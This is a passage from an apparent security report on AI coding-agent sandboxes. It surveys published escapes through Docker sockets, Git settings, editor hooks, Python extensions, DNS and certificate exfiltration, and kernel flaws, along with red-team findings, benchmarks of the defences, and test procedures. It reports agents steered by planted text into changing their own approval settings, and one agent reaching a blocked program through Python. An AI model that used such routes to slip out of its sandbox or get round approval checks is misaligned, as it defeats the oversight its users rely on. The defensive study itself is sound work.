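| Antigravity | macOS profile | The profile allowed whatever it didn't forbid, and it omitted a system feature | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
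| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | macOS profile | The agent could ask Docker, which runs outside the sandbox, to act for it | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI classed it as informational, and Google said its documentation covered the risk |
| Cursor | Limit on writing outside the workspace | An extension outside the sandbox ran a Python program that the agent had changed | Cursor fixed it |
| Cursor | Protection of Git's settings | The rules relied on a folder name that Git doesn't require | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
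| Cursor | Limit on running commands outside the sandbox | Cursor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Secure Mode | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Some accounts overstate the vendors' fixes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had patched their products. But only three vendors make the four products, and according to the same article, Google didn't patch Antigravity. Pillar's own summary, by Cohen and colleagues, lists the Docker problem as fixed, although Pillar's detailed report credits only Cursor with a fix.

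### Profiles that leave something out

A sandbox profile can block everything except what it lists, or allow everything except what it lists. Antigravity's profile was the second type, a denylist, so its developers had to anticipate every dangerous feature of macOS, and they missed one.

macOS marks files that a sandboxed program creates, and its launch service refuses to run marked programs. The feature missing from Antigravity's profile let an attacker create a program without the mark. The launch service would then start it outside the sandbox, with all the user's permissions. Apple had repaired a related flaw in 2023, but Lisichkin found that the repair made no difference under such a permissive profile.

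The attack didn't work with Antigravity's default settings, because it required Secure Mode to be off. It also required the terminal sandbox to be on and commands to run without the user's approval. This combination is plausible, since people often turn on a sandbox to avoid approval prompts.

The fix is to forbid everything by default. Developers often avoid this because it breaks things at first, and Lisichkin warns that they may spend a week tracing unexplained hangs to a system service they forgot to allow. But if they leave something off an allowlist, someone notices because the agent stops working, whereas a gap in a denylist causes no visible trouble until an attacker finds it.

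### Local services that act for the agent

The profiles for Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already forbade everything by default, which closed the route through the launch service. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found another route that worked against all three.

Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers, has a background service that takes requests through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The profiles limited what the agent's own processes could do, but let them contact this service. An attacker who steered the agent could make Docker start a container with access to the user's whole home folder, including private keys and browser data. This worked even though the agent's processes wrote only to permitted folders, because the profiles didn't cover Docker.

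This risk is older than AI agents. Docker's main service normally runs as root, the account with full control of a machine, and Docker advises that only trusted users should control that service. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a sandbox tool, cites this advice and now gives agents access to Docker only if the user asks for it, and displays a warning.

The three vendors received nearly identical reports. Cursor agreed that the agent shouldn't be able to reach Docker from the sandbox and shipped a fix. OpenAI agreed that Codex shouldn't behave this way and paid for the report, but declined to issue a CVE number because the attack depended on the user's configuration. It said that Codex's current permission system blocks such sockets unless the active profile explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

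OpenAI's position is reasonable if the block works, which testers can check. Google's is weaker because a user who turns on a sandbox probably expects it to protect the home folder. But the attack required network access, which Cursor's users have to turn on separately. The demonstrations against Antigravity and the three other products also used direct instructions to the agent. Planted text could carry the same instructions, but Lisichkin gives no success rate for that.

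Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues list package managers, cloud command-line tools, build services and local databases as programs on a developer's machine that might act for an agent. A sandbox should block access to any such program that the task doesn't need. If the invented company's agent needed Docker to run its tests, the company could put the agent and a separate copy of Docker in a disposable virtual machine, and keep the developer's copy out of reach.

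### Project files that run later

Four of Pillar's seven findings required no breach of the sandbox. In each, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran something because of that file. The Python case in Cursor had three steps:

1. The agent changes the copy of Python that the project keeps in the workspace.
2. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for copies of Python in the project.
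3. The extension runs the changed copy to identify it, and the attacker's code gets the user's permissions.

The sandbox permitted only a write inside the workspace, which the agent needs for its job. The extension also worked as intended, and the sandbox's rules didn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox do with the files it has written. A sandbox that controls only the first two can fail to protect the user even if it enforces its policy perfectly.

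Cursor's agent could get code out of its sandbox in a similar way through Git. A project's Git settings can name a helper program for Git to run when it checks for changed files. Cursor's rules protected the folder where Git usually keeps its settings, but Git also accepts a folder with a different name. The agent could create such a folder with settings that named a helper, and Cursor's Git extension would then run the helper outside the sandbox.

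Another Cursor flaw involved hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as the start of a session. Cursor read hooks from a settings file in the workspace. In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task file, which tells an editor how to build or start a project, and the editor later ran the task.

All these features save developers time and predate agents. The tools trust a project's settings because their designers assumed that one colleague had written the settings and another had reviewed them. An agent can write the same settings files in seconds, and the editor may act on them before anyone reviews them.

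Lisichkin argues in the Antigravity report that a sandbox for agents shouldn't share the host's kernel. That would help against some attacks, but probably not these four. If the agent worked in a virtual machine and shared its project folder with an editor on the host, the editor would still run the changed copy of Python.

The most reliable fix is to run the extension, Git and the editor's tasks under the same restrictions as the agent. Cohen and colleagues also recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. This helps, but the product must recognise every such file, and a list of names can easily miss one, as Cursor's Git rule did. At the invented company, developers could review the agent's changes as plain text on the repository's website before opening the files in an editor on their own machines.

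### The same pattern in Cymulate's tests

Three months before Pillar's series, the security company Cymulate published similar results for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber assumed that an attacker could already run code in the sandbox or steer the agent's tools. They looked for files that the attacker could change to affect what the product did outside the sandbox, usually the next time it started.

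On Linux, Claude Code made its project settings file read-only inside the sandbox, but only if the file existed when the session began, and most projects don't have one. An attacker's code could create the file and add a hook, which ran outside the sandbox when the user next started Claude Code. Anthropic received the report on 5 January 2026 and deployed a fix 16 days later, in version 2.1.2. The hook settings in Pillar's Cursor finding used Claude Code's format, so Cursor needed its own fix for largely the same mistake.

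Gemini CLI ran its sandbox in a container but gave the container write access to the user's personal settings folder. A hook added there would run outside the container in every later session, in any project. The folder also held a token for the user's Google account, which an attacker could copy and use from another machine without waiting for the next session.

On Windows, Gemini CLI had a different fault. To start a container, it looked for the container software in the project folder before the system's folders, so a malicious program with the same name in a downloaded project would run before the sandbox existed. Kalendarov and colleagues reported these faults in early January. When they published on 7 April, Google had neither fixed the problems nor announced a decision.

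The file-editing tool in Codex could create Codex's settings folder in a project that lacked one. Those settings control the sandbox and the approval rules, and can also specify a command to run for desktop notifications. Codex ran that command outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was on. OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file needed the user's approval.

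Kalendarov and colleagues replied that their demonstration had created the missing folder without any approval prompt, and OpenAI didn't respond. The researchers have the better argument on scope, because a sandbox exists to limit what an agent can do after prompt injection has misled it. The two accounts conflict on the approval prompt, so testers would have to check whether it appears in the version their client uses.

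Pillar and Cymulate both found that code escapes mainly because the agent can write files that software outside the sandbox trusts. Both also found protections that depended on the wrong detail, such as a folder's name or whether a file already existed. Pillar's findings also involve editor extensions, Git and Docker, while Cymulate's mostly concern the agent's own settings. Both companies sell products that address these attacks, and neither reports how many attempts failed, so their work can't show how common such flaws are. But two teams found the same mistake in products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, so it is unlikely to be one vendor's oversight.

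Cymulate advises users to run agents in a dedicated container or virtual machine without access to sensitive folders on the host. This would have protected the Google token, but it wouldn't help a developer who then opened the same project in an editor outside the container.

### Gaps in the isolation itself

Some attacks do defeat the sandbox's isolation. In SandboxEscapeBench (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, leading models escaped containers with known weaknesses but found no new flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

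#### Excessive privileges and writable mounts

Container software normally withholds powerful permissions, such as direct access to the host's devices. A developer can grant most of them with one "privileged" setting, perhaps because a build failed without it. Code in the container can then change the host. The company should run the container as an ordinary user and give it only the permissions that the tests need.

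A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. If the mount is writable, code inside the sandbox can change the host's files, as with Gemini CLI's settings folder. The invented company can avoid this by copying the repository into the container and copying out only the changes it plans to review. If the tests need other files from the host, the company can mount them read-only, but the agent can still disclose anything it can read.

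#### Unpatched kernels

A well-configured container still depends on the host's kernel. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post by the operator of a sandbox service, illustrates the problem with a Linux flaw of that name. The flaw let an attacker change the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory, which all the containers on a machine share. The kernel also enforces the containers' limits, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass them all. The operator reports that its own isolation held when it tested the attack on an unpatched kernel, though it had a commercial interest in that result.

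Code can also escape from a virtual machine through a flaw in the host's kernel. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its sandbox. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes a flaw found during that challenge, in the host kernel code that processes network traffic from virtual machines. The guest's separate kernel offered no protection, because the host had to handle the guest's packets. Yibelo's team developed the flaw into a complete escape in its own test environment, and reports finding no configuration mistakes in Vercel's sandbox.

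The demonstration may overstate the danger to a typical production system. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo ran Firecracker, the software that manages the microVM, as root and without its usual extra restrictions, which would have limited what the attacker could do next. Amazon said that three of its main computing services, EC2, Lambda and Fargate, were unaffected.

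Other operators had to patch the host's kernel and restart the host, because no change inside the virtual machine could fix the flaw. Some Linux distributors were still preparing patches at the end of October. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* mentions another escape, Januscape, which a different researcher found in the same Linux virtualisation system. A virtual machine is still a better boundary than a container for hostile code, because escaping it usually requires a rarer kind of flaw, but the operator has to keep the host up to date.

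A company that rents its sandbox from a provider can't apply the patch itself. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, suggests asking a container provider whether it has patched every host and how long its customers were exposed. The same questions apply to virtual machine providers, including E2B.

### Data that gets past the network filter

A sandbox can block code from reaching the host's files but still let it send out a customer's records. Network egress filters often miss traffic that administrators don't think of as a connection.

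The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, is a common gap. A lookup for a name in an attacker's domain can reach a server that the attacker runs, so the lookup can carry data out and the answer can carry instructions back. BeyondTrust found this flaw in AgentCore's code interpreter, which couldn't make ordinary connections in its supposedly isolated mode but could still look up names. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reported in March that Amazon considered this intended behaviour and advised customers who needed complete isolation to run the interpreter in a private network and filter DNS there.

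Vercel Sandbox does filter DNS. Its firewall applies the same list of permitted domains to lookups and connections, according to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup AIR reported another way around that list that involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to a server on the approved list. When that server processed the certificate, it could send data from the sandbox to an attacker's server. The firewall detected only a connection to an approved server, so an agent could leak secrets without the sandbox ever contacting the attacker.

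AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel didn't yet know how to fix the flaw and needed time to work it out. No patch was available when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Vercel hadn't responded to Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes only from AIR.

This flaw is harder to fix than the DNS gap because the forbidden connection starts on a server the sandbox provider doesn't control. Removing servers from the approved list gives an attacker fewer to try. Vercel also lets customers change the network rules while a sandbox is running, so they can allow downloads while the agent installs its software, then block all traffic before it runs untrusted code. That would work for the invented company's test suite if the tests don't need a network.

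Keeping secrets out of the sandbox also helps. Vercel's firewall can add a credential to a request after the request leaves the microVM, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. An attacker could then leak the project's source code but not the credential.

The component that adds credentials needs its own checks. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, has such a component. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw that let a third-party agent kit (a package that configures an agent) change where credentials went after the user had approved the original destinations, without requiring new approval. The product could therefore send an API key to an attacker while the microVM remained intact. The flaw affected the credentials of 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

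### Testing the boundary

The invented company's scope covers the test container but no developer's laptop. To try the routes Pillar found, testers would need the client to add one. It should be a spare machine with the company's usual editor, extensions and agent settings, but no real credentials or customer data.

First, the testers find out which files and folders the agent can write to. They replace the model with a script that tries to create, change and rename files throughout the workspace and in any other folder that the sandbox shares with the host. They start from a fresh project without optional settings files, because the flaws that Cymulate found in Claude Code and Codex appeared only when a file or folder was missing.

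Next, they find out which outside programs read those files. They turn on the operating system's file-access log, then open the project in the editor, run Git and restart the agent. The log may reveal a program nobody had thought of, such as a backup tool or a virus scanner. A program that runs a file or takes commands from it is much more of a concern than one that only copies or displays it.

Finally, the testers check what each program does with the file. They use a harmless marker program that writes to a dedicated test folder outside the sandbox, recording a unique code, the time and the account it runs under.

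| What the agent writes | Outside program that reads it | Evidence of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| A settings file that names the marker as a hook | The agent's harness, at its next start | The code appears outside the sandbox |
| A copy of Python that only runs the marker | The editor's Python extension | The code appears when the editor opens the project |
| Git settings that name the marker as a helper | Git, when the editor or a developer starts it | The code appears when Git checks for changes |
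| A task that runs the marker | The editor | The code appears without anyone choosing to run the task |

The testers need two controls. First, they open an unchanged copy of the project, which should leave no code in the marker folder. Second, they have the script try to write to that folder directly from inside the sandbox, which should fail. If the write succeeds, the sandbox is off or broken, and a code in the folder won't show that an outside program was responsible.

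Many of these escapes need a second session, so the testers should end the agent's session, restart the editor and the agent, and check the folder again. If the code appears there, the escape worked. Under the scope, the testers must stop once they gain any access outside the container, and the marker only records that it ran. The company's security staff can then try to find the same event in their logs and trace it to the file that the agent wrote.

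The script can test local services by requesting each one's version number from inside the sandbox. If Docker responds, the agent can reach it, and the testers can report that access without starting a container. They should repeat the request with network access on and off, since the attack on Cursor depended on that setting.

To test the network restrictions, the testers set up two servers of their own and put only one on the approved list. The script sends a different planted code to each server, first through an ordinary connection and then through a DNS lookup. The testers check the logs of both servers and of the DNS server for their test domain, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. They repeat the test after any change to the agent's configuration or add-ons, because the repeat could reveal a fault like the one in Docker Sandboxes. They shouldn't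 try to reproduce the certificate flaw through an approved server that belongs to someone else. The client can ask Vercel whether it has released a fix.

Testers can find excessive privileges and writable mounts by reading the container's actual settings on the host, then confirm that a mount is writable by writing a marker file to it. Vercel (2026) paid only for live proof of a broken boundary in its own challenge and refused reports based on code analysis alone. That standard suits the marker test, but trying to exploit a kernel flaw could crash the host and everything else running on it. Testers should instead compare the host's kernel version with its supplier's security notices and report any missing patch.

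## Which weaknesses recur across assessments, and which defences hold?

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far in products they chose to attack. Their published reports don't show which flaws a tester is likely to find in a company's own agent. Teams that assess many agents are more likely to know, but few publish their findings.

### NVIDIA's six months of assessments

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes what the company's AI Red Team found in six months of assessments. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day without supervision, and most took instructions through a chat. When an agent was exploitable, the testers usually saw the same four failures, whatever harness it used.

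The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone on the internal network. An unauthorised person could therefore use those accounts through the agent, as Asha did with Ben's contracts. The testers could often also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere.

Many agents also had tools that let them run arbitrary code. This was usually a shell, but a tool for writing files could be enough if another program later ran the file. Many had no limits on outbound network traffic, so the testers could send data out or connect directly to the machine. Finally, the agents could read secrets in plain text, including tokens that the testers found in repositories, environment files, command histories and environment variables.

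Two controls slowed the testers down. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were "significantly harder to test". Where egress limits worked, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself. They had to steer the conversation, get past output filters and start again whenever the agent began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. The egress limits didn't protect the secrets, because the testers could often persuade the agent to print them in the chat.

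NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents the team assessed, whose they were, how many were exploitable or how many had each failure, so "most common" could mean nine agents in ten or four in ten. The list covers only the agents that the testers broke, so readers can't tell from it whether the others had better controls or less to attack. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since the sandbox software it recommends includes its own. The account is still useful for deciding what to test first, but a company can't use it to estimate the chance that its own agent has a given weakness.

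### How small flaws combine

*Takedown*, Lee and colleagues' study of eight coding agents, does give counts. The researchers first listed each agent's tools and the ways outside text could reach it. They then recorded the messages between each agent and its model, and watched which settings changed as the agent worked. Finally, they read the source code of the five open-source agents and reverse-engineered what they could of the rest. Two agents ran partly on their makers' servers, where the researchers could only observe behaviour.

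Of the 15 security issues reported, five concerned how a harness splits a line of text into commands. Three involved file operations, and three involved approval steps that were missing or could be bypassed. Two agents would run tools that the user had disabled. The last two issues were a faulty allowlist and a diagram feature that could send data out.

Separate flaws often combined into a complete attack. The agent that kept its approval setting in the workspace could read a planted web page, follow its instructions to change the setting, and then run a command without approval. Fetching a page and editing a workspace file are both normal work for a coding agent.

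Another agent included a list of the project's file names in the context of every task. An outsider could put an instruction in the name of a file in a third-party module, and the model would read it as soon as the user asked for anything. This agent also relied on the model to flag which of its own commands needed approval, so the planted instruction could direct the model not to flag a command.

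By combining flaws in this way, the researchers got five of the eight agents to run arbitrary commands and four to leak files from anywhere on the machine, all without the user's approval. Fixing any one of the flaws used in an attack would have stopped that attack. The study doesn't estimate how often a model would follow the planted text, and the makers may have changed their products since 2025.

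The list of 15 issues also leaves out behaviour that the makers considered intended. All 15 are in five of the eight agents, but one of the other three ran commands without approval by default. A product can therefore look safer than it is because its maker doesn't count a risky behaviour as a flaw.

### Figures from a seller of tests

The largest set of test results comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a press release from April 2026, reports that testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of application. That share was up from 21% a year earlier, according to the Cyentia Institute's analysis of the data, *State of Pentesting Report 2026*.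 The full data set covers more than 16,500 tests over five years.

These figures cover AI applications in general, so they include chatbots with no tools as well as agents that can deploy software. They also describe only organisations that chose to buy Cobalt's tests. A high share of serious findings doesn't mean a large number of them. A test that found one serious flaw out of three would have the same share as a test that found ten out of thirty.

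Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low repair rate largely to faults in the models, which customers often can't fix. That is plausible for customers that use another company's model, but they can still remove a tool or restrict a credential's permissions. Some of these findings may therefore have gone unfixed because the test report described how the model misbehaved but not what systems or data the misbehaviour could affect. AI findings may also be newer on average, which would have given customers less time to fix them.

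Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* claims that two serious AI vulnerabilities stay open for each one that a customer fixes, but Cobalt's own repair rate of 38% implies about 1.6. The same page recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells.

### Where different kinds of source agree

Cobalt's published figures don't show which weaknesses led to the ratings. Comparing sources with different approaches helps identify the weaknesses that recur. A team testing a deployed agent can see who in the company has access to it. Academic researchers usually examine several products using one method. Security companies look for striking flaws in well-known software.

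*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces publicly reported attacks back to faults in the surrounding system. One of its cases is Amp, a coding agent that could run arbitrary commands after changing its own settings file. The paper proposes preventing agents from changing such files.

| Weakness | Teams testing agents for a client or employer | Academic studies | Security companies and independent researchers |
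|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised people can use the agent or its tools | NVIDIA | The study of 119 MCP servers with OAuth | Padilla, Pillar |
| Planted text can lead to arbitrary commands | NVIDIA | Lee and colleagues | Adversa AI, Pillar |
| Data can leave by an unguarded route | NVIDIA, Trail of Bits | Lee and colleagues | BeyondTrust, AIR |
| The agent can read secrets | NVIDIA | Lee and colleagues, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Sonrai Security, Unit 42 |
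| The agent can change its own settings or instructions | NVIDIA | Lee and colleagues, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Pillar, Cymulate |
| The agent has access that its task doesn't need | NVIDIA, Trail of Bits | Lee and colleagues | Unit 42, BeyondTrust |

Every weakness in the table appears in all three columns, so none is likely to be a product of one method. However, the researchers read each other's work and look for similar faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them examined coding agents, so the table is less informative about agents that book travel or handle insurance claims.

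Published research probably understates poor access control more than any other weakness. A researcher who installs a product on a test machine is its only user, so they can't discover that a company has connected it to a chat open to every employee. The academic and independent evidence in that row is about MCP servers, while NVIDIA's is about the agents themselves.

Faulty command checks have the longest public record. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's command approval. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 are spread over ten products. The total partly reflects how closely people have examined OpenClaw.

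### NVIDIA's nine controls

The same NVIDIA team published a list of defences six months before it described the four failures. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls three controls mandatory and recommends six more. It mainly covers coding agents on developers' machines and treats indirect prompt injection as the main threat.

| Control | Status | Weakness it addresses | Reason |
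|---|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to known destinations | Mandatory | Unguarded routes for data | An attacker could otherwise remove data or control the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Arbitrary commands | Some files there run automatically, for example at login |
| Block the agent from changing its settings and extensions | Mandatory | Changes to its own settings | Hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox |
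| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Readable secrets, unneeded access | An attacker could otherwise explore the whole machine |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Arbitrary commands | Many sandboxes cover only the shell |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Arbitrary commands | A flaw in a shared kernel would expose the host |
| Ask the user about every exception, every time | Recommended | Arbitrary commands, unguarded routes | An attack could reuse a remembered approval |
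| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Readable secrets | Programs in the sandbox often inherit all the user's secrets |
| Destroy and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Readable secrets | Old credentials and code build up |

NVIDIA suggests applying these controls in tiers. The company using the agent first writes a denylist of critical files that no user can override. The agent can then read and write freely in its workspace, except for settings files. Administrators allow a few specific operations that the work requires, and the user decides on anything else case by case. This limits the number of approval prompts, because people stop reading them when there are too many.

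None of the nine controls limits who may use the agent, although NVIDIA later found the lack of such limits to be the most common failure. Access control matters little on a developer's laptop, which normally has one user, but it does matter for an agent in a shared chat, and the July guidance puts it first. At the invented company, it would stop an unauthorised employee from giving the agent orders in the staff chat. It would do little about tickets, because the agent has to read what strangers write in them.

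The team also seems to have changed its mind about command rules. In January it said operating system limits should make them redundant, though still useful as a backup. In July it recommended a strict allowlist, along with isolation and egress limits, for any agent that must have a shell.

### Do the controls work when someone measures them?

NVIDIA bases its list on experience and gives no test results. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar controls by turning them on and off in six products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and planted hostile material in files, tool descriptions and outside services. Every product used the same model, GLM-5.2, and ran each task ten times in each setting.

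Automatic checks tested for harmful effects, such as a deleted file or a stolen marker, and for completion of the user's task. The table gives the share of checks that found each, first without the control and then with it.

| Control | Harmful effects | Requested work |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
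| Review of approval requests by a second model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each control was tested with different tasks and attacks, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the controls. For example, the denylist was tested against attacks that weren't specifically designed to evade it. Adversa AI's commands were disguised to evade filters, and they got past most of the ones they were tested against.

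Results also varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limits on file paths cut harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is possibly because Codex applied its limit through a sandbox that also covers commands, whereas a limit on the file tools alone still lets an agent change the same files through the shell.

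The command allowlist had a similar weakness. In one run with Qwen Code, the harness blocked a planted program, and the agent then started it through Python, which the allowlist permitted. The attacker didn't have to know about this route, because the agent found it while trying to finish what it took to be its job.

Li measured what happens when Codex's allow rules exempt commands from its sandbox. The read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases where an apparently harmless program could write a file or start another program. But when the user had also written rules allowing such programs, Codex ran 39 of the 55 outside the sandbox. Testers should therefore try the sandbox and allow rules together as well as separately.

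### What strict controls cost

Network isolation and read-only mode nearly eliminated the harmful effects in the benchmark, but the agents also did much less of their work. In one task, the agent had to install a software package that then tried to send data to an attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the installation and the transfer. Network isolation caused 162 work checks to fail, and 161 of them involved connections that the task required.

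A company could avoid much of this loss by using an allowlist of destinations, as NVIDIA recommends, instead of a complete block. The invented company's test container can connect only to the company's own package store, so the package could install but its message to the attacker would fail. However, someone has to maintain the list, and the agent will stop working whenever a task needs an address that isn't on it.

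When the researchers marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI wouldn't run, which prevented every attack but also prevented it from doing any work. In the other four products, the same setting didn't reduce the amount of work completed, but the rate of harmful effects was still 50.4%.

Stricter command checkers let through fewer commands that should need approval, but they also interrupt users more often about harmless ones. Li tested the checkers of several agents on 161 harmless commands that only read data and 316 that did more. Codex asked for approval of 37 of the harmless commands and Mistral Vibe of 28, and each let through only 2 of the 316. The checkers that asked about fewer than 4% of the harmless commands let through between 12 and 53 of the 316.

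Li also built a stricter design, ShellPlan. It interprets each command once, checks every argument against a list of permitted forms and starts the program directly, with no shell to reinterpret the text. It allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases in the study's fixed tests. On recorded sessions from one set of coding agents, it approved 75.2% of the steps that only read data. On another set it approved none of 108, because every command began by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. A few additions might fix that, but the result shows that one small missing feature in a strict control can stop an agent from doing anything.

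Some protections disrupt an agent's work less. Moving an agent's settings out of its reach shouldn't interfere with most tasks, and an agent can do the same work with a short-lived credential as with a permanent one. A separate kernel adds some delay, but NVIDIA notes that the delay is often small compared with the time the model takes to answer. The command denylist in the benchmark raised the share of completed work, partly because it stopped agents from copying a signing key into reports that were supposed to be safe to share.

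### Rules in the prompt and models as judges

Many companies try to avoid these costs by relying on a model for defence. The defence NVIDIA sees most often is an instruction in the system prompt to avoid dangerous actions. Some companies add a second model, called a judge, to review the agent's inputs or proposed actions. Both defences depend on how a model interprets text that an attacker may have written.

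The red team reports that three techniques reliably defeat them. Testers gave the agent a false context, such as debugging, in which a harmful action seemed legitimate. They moved towards the goal gradually, so each request looked reasonable after the last. They also asked for ordinary tasks with harmful side effects, such as installing a package that runs its own code.

Judges are particularly weak against attacks that use ordinary tasks. A coding agent has to run tests and install packages, so a judge can't block these commands without making the agent useless, but allowing them may also allow the attack. Lynch presented the package technique in August 2025, and nearly a year later NVIDIA still found it "extremely effective".

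In their benchmark, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a filter in the open-source agent gptme that looked for suspicious phrases in tool results and warned the model about them. Harmful effects fell only from 16 of 60 checks to 14, probably because the planted text looked like normal instructions for the job. The filter is ordinary code, but like a rule in the prompt, it protects the user only if the model acts on its warnings.

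#### The best case for a judge

A judge model that can block actions works much better than a warning. In the same benchmark, harmful effects fell from 95.6% to 29.2% when a separate judge model reviewed approval requests that the harness would otherwise have granted automatically. In Gemini CLI they fell from 100% to 3.3%, and the agent completed almost as much work as before. In Codex they fell only from 96.7% to 81.7%. Both harnesses used the same judge, so the difference probably lies in which actions each one submitted for review.

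Li compared a judge directly with deterministic controls. Ten models each attempted nine tasks that contained attacks and ten that didn't, under four conditions. No one was available to approve blocked commands, so they failed.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | Typical delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Command filter based on Roo Code's | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
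| Model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

The judge was far better than the ordinary filter, and agents finished more work with it than with ShellPlan. So a control isn't necessarily good because it is deterministic. A filter that misreads a command will misread it every time, so an attacker who knows this needs only one attempt.

ShellPlan had a lower completion rate, but four of the ten ordinary tasks deliberately asked for shell features that it doesn't support. The six most capable models in the study completed all their standard development tasks under ShellPlan, and most of the drop in completion came from smaller models that failed to find another way to do the job. Li designed both ShellPlan and the comparison, so an independent test might be less favourable.

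Models can also refuse harmful commands on their own. In 92 trials of complete products, Li asked agents to run commands that the study had already shown to be harmful. The model refused in 9 trials, while the harness stopped the command in only 4. This comparison is biased against the harnesses, because their checks were known to miss most of the commands. All nine refusals came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and none from GPT-5.6 Luna, the other model in these trials.

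NVIDIA agrees that newer models help, reporting that the most advanced ones are harder to manipulate. It recommends them especially as judges, but it puts this last in its list of controls and gives no measurements. It also says that testers with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of these models.

The main reason not to rely on a judge alone is that a real attacker can revise a failed attempt and try again. Six successes in 90 is a low rate, but it was measured on a fixed set of attacks. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, planted instructions almost never worked against GPT-5.5 at first, but they succeeded on most tasks after repeated revision. Withholding a credential from the agent avoids this problem, because retrying can't make the agent use a credential it doesn't have.

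Ordinary code, however, cannot distinguish some harmful actions from permitted ones. For example, the invented company's agent must be able to answer tickets, but no rule about recipients or records will detect a reply that gives a customer dangerously bad advice. A judge might detect it, and could also reduce the number of prompts that reach staff, so they could give more attention to releases.

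### Combining them

For the invented company, deterministic controls should limit what the agent can reach. The agent needs restricted access to the staff chat, a test container without secrets, a short list of network destinations and settings files it can't change. A judge can then review replies and unusual commands within those limits. If the judge fails, an attacker might get the agent to send a misleading reply, but wouldn't obtain the customer database.

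Testers should first try to bypass each deterministic control with the judge turned off, so that the judge's refusals don't hide a gap. They can then turn the judge on, repeat the attempts and record how many it stops, how much ordinary work it blocks and how long it takes.

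## How are findings rated, and what does a clean result prove?

A ticket that steers the agent on one try may have no effect on the next, even if nobody has changed the system. So if an attempt fails when testers repeat it with a judge turned on, the judge may not be the reason. Testers also can't rate a finding, or call an agent safe, after one try.

### Why an attempt can fail once and succeed later

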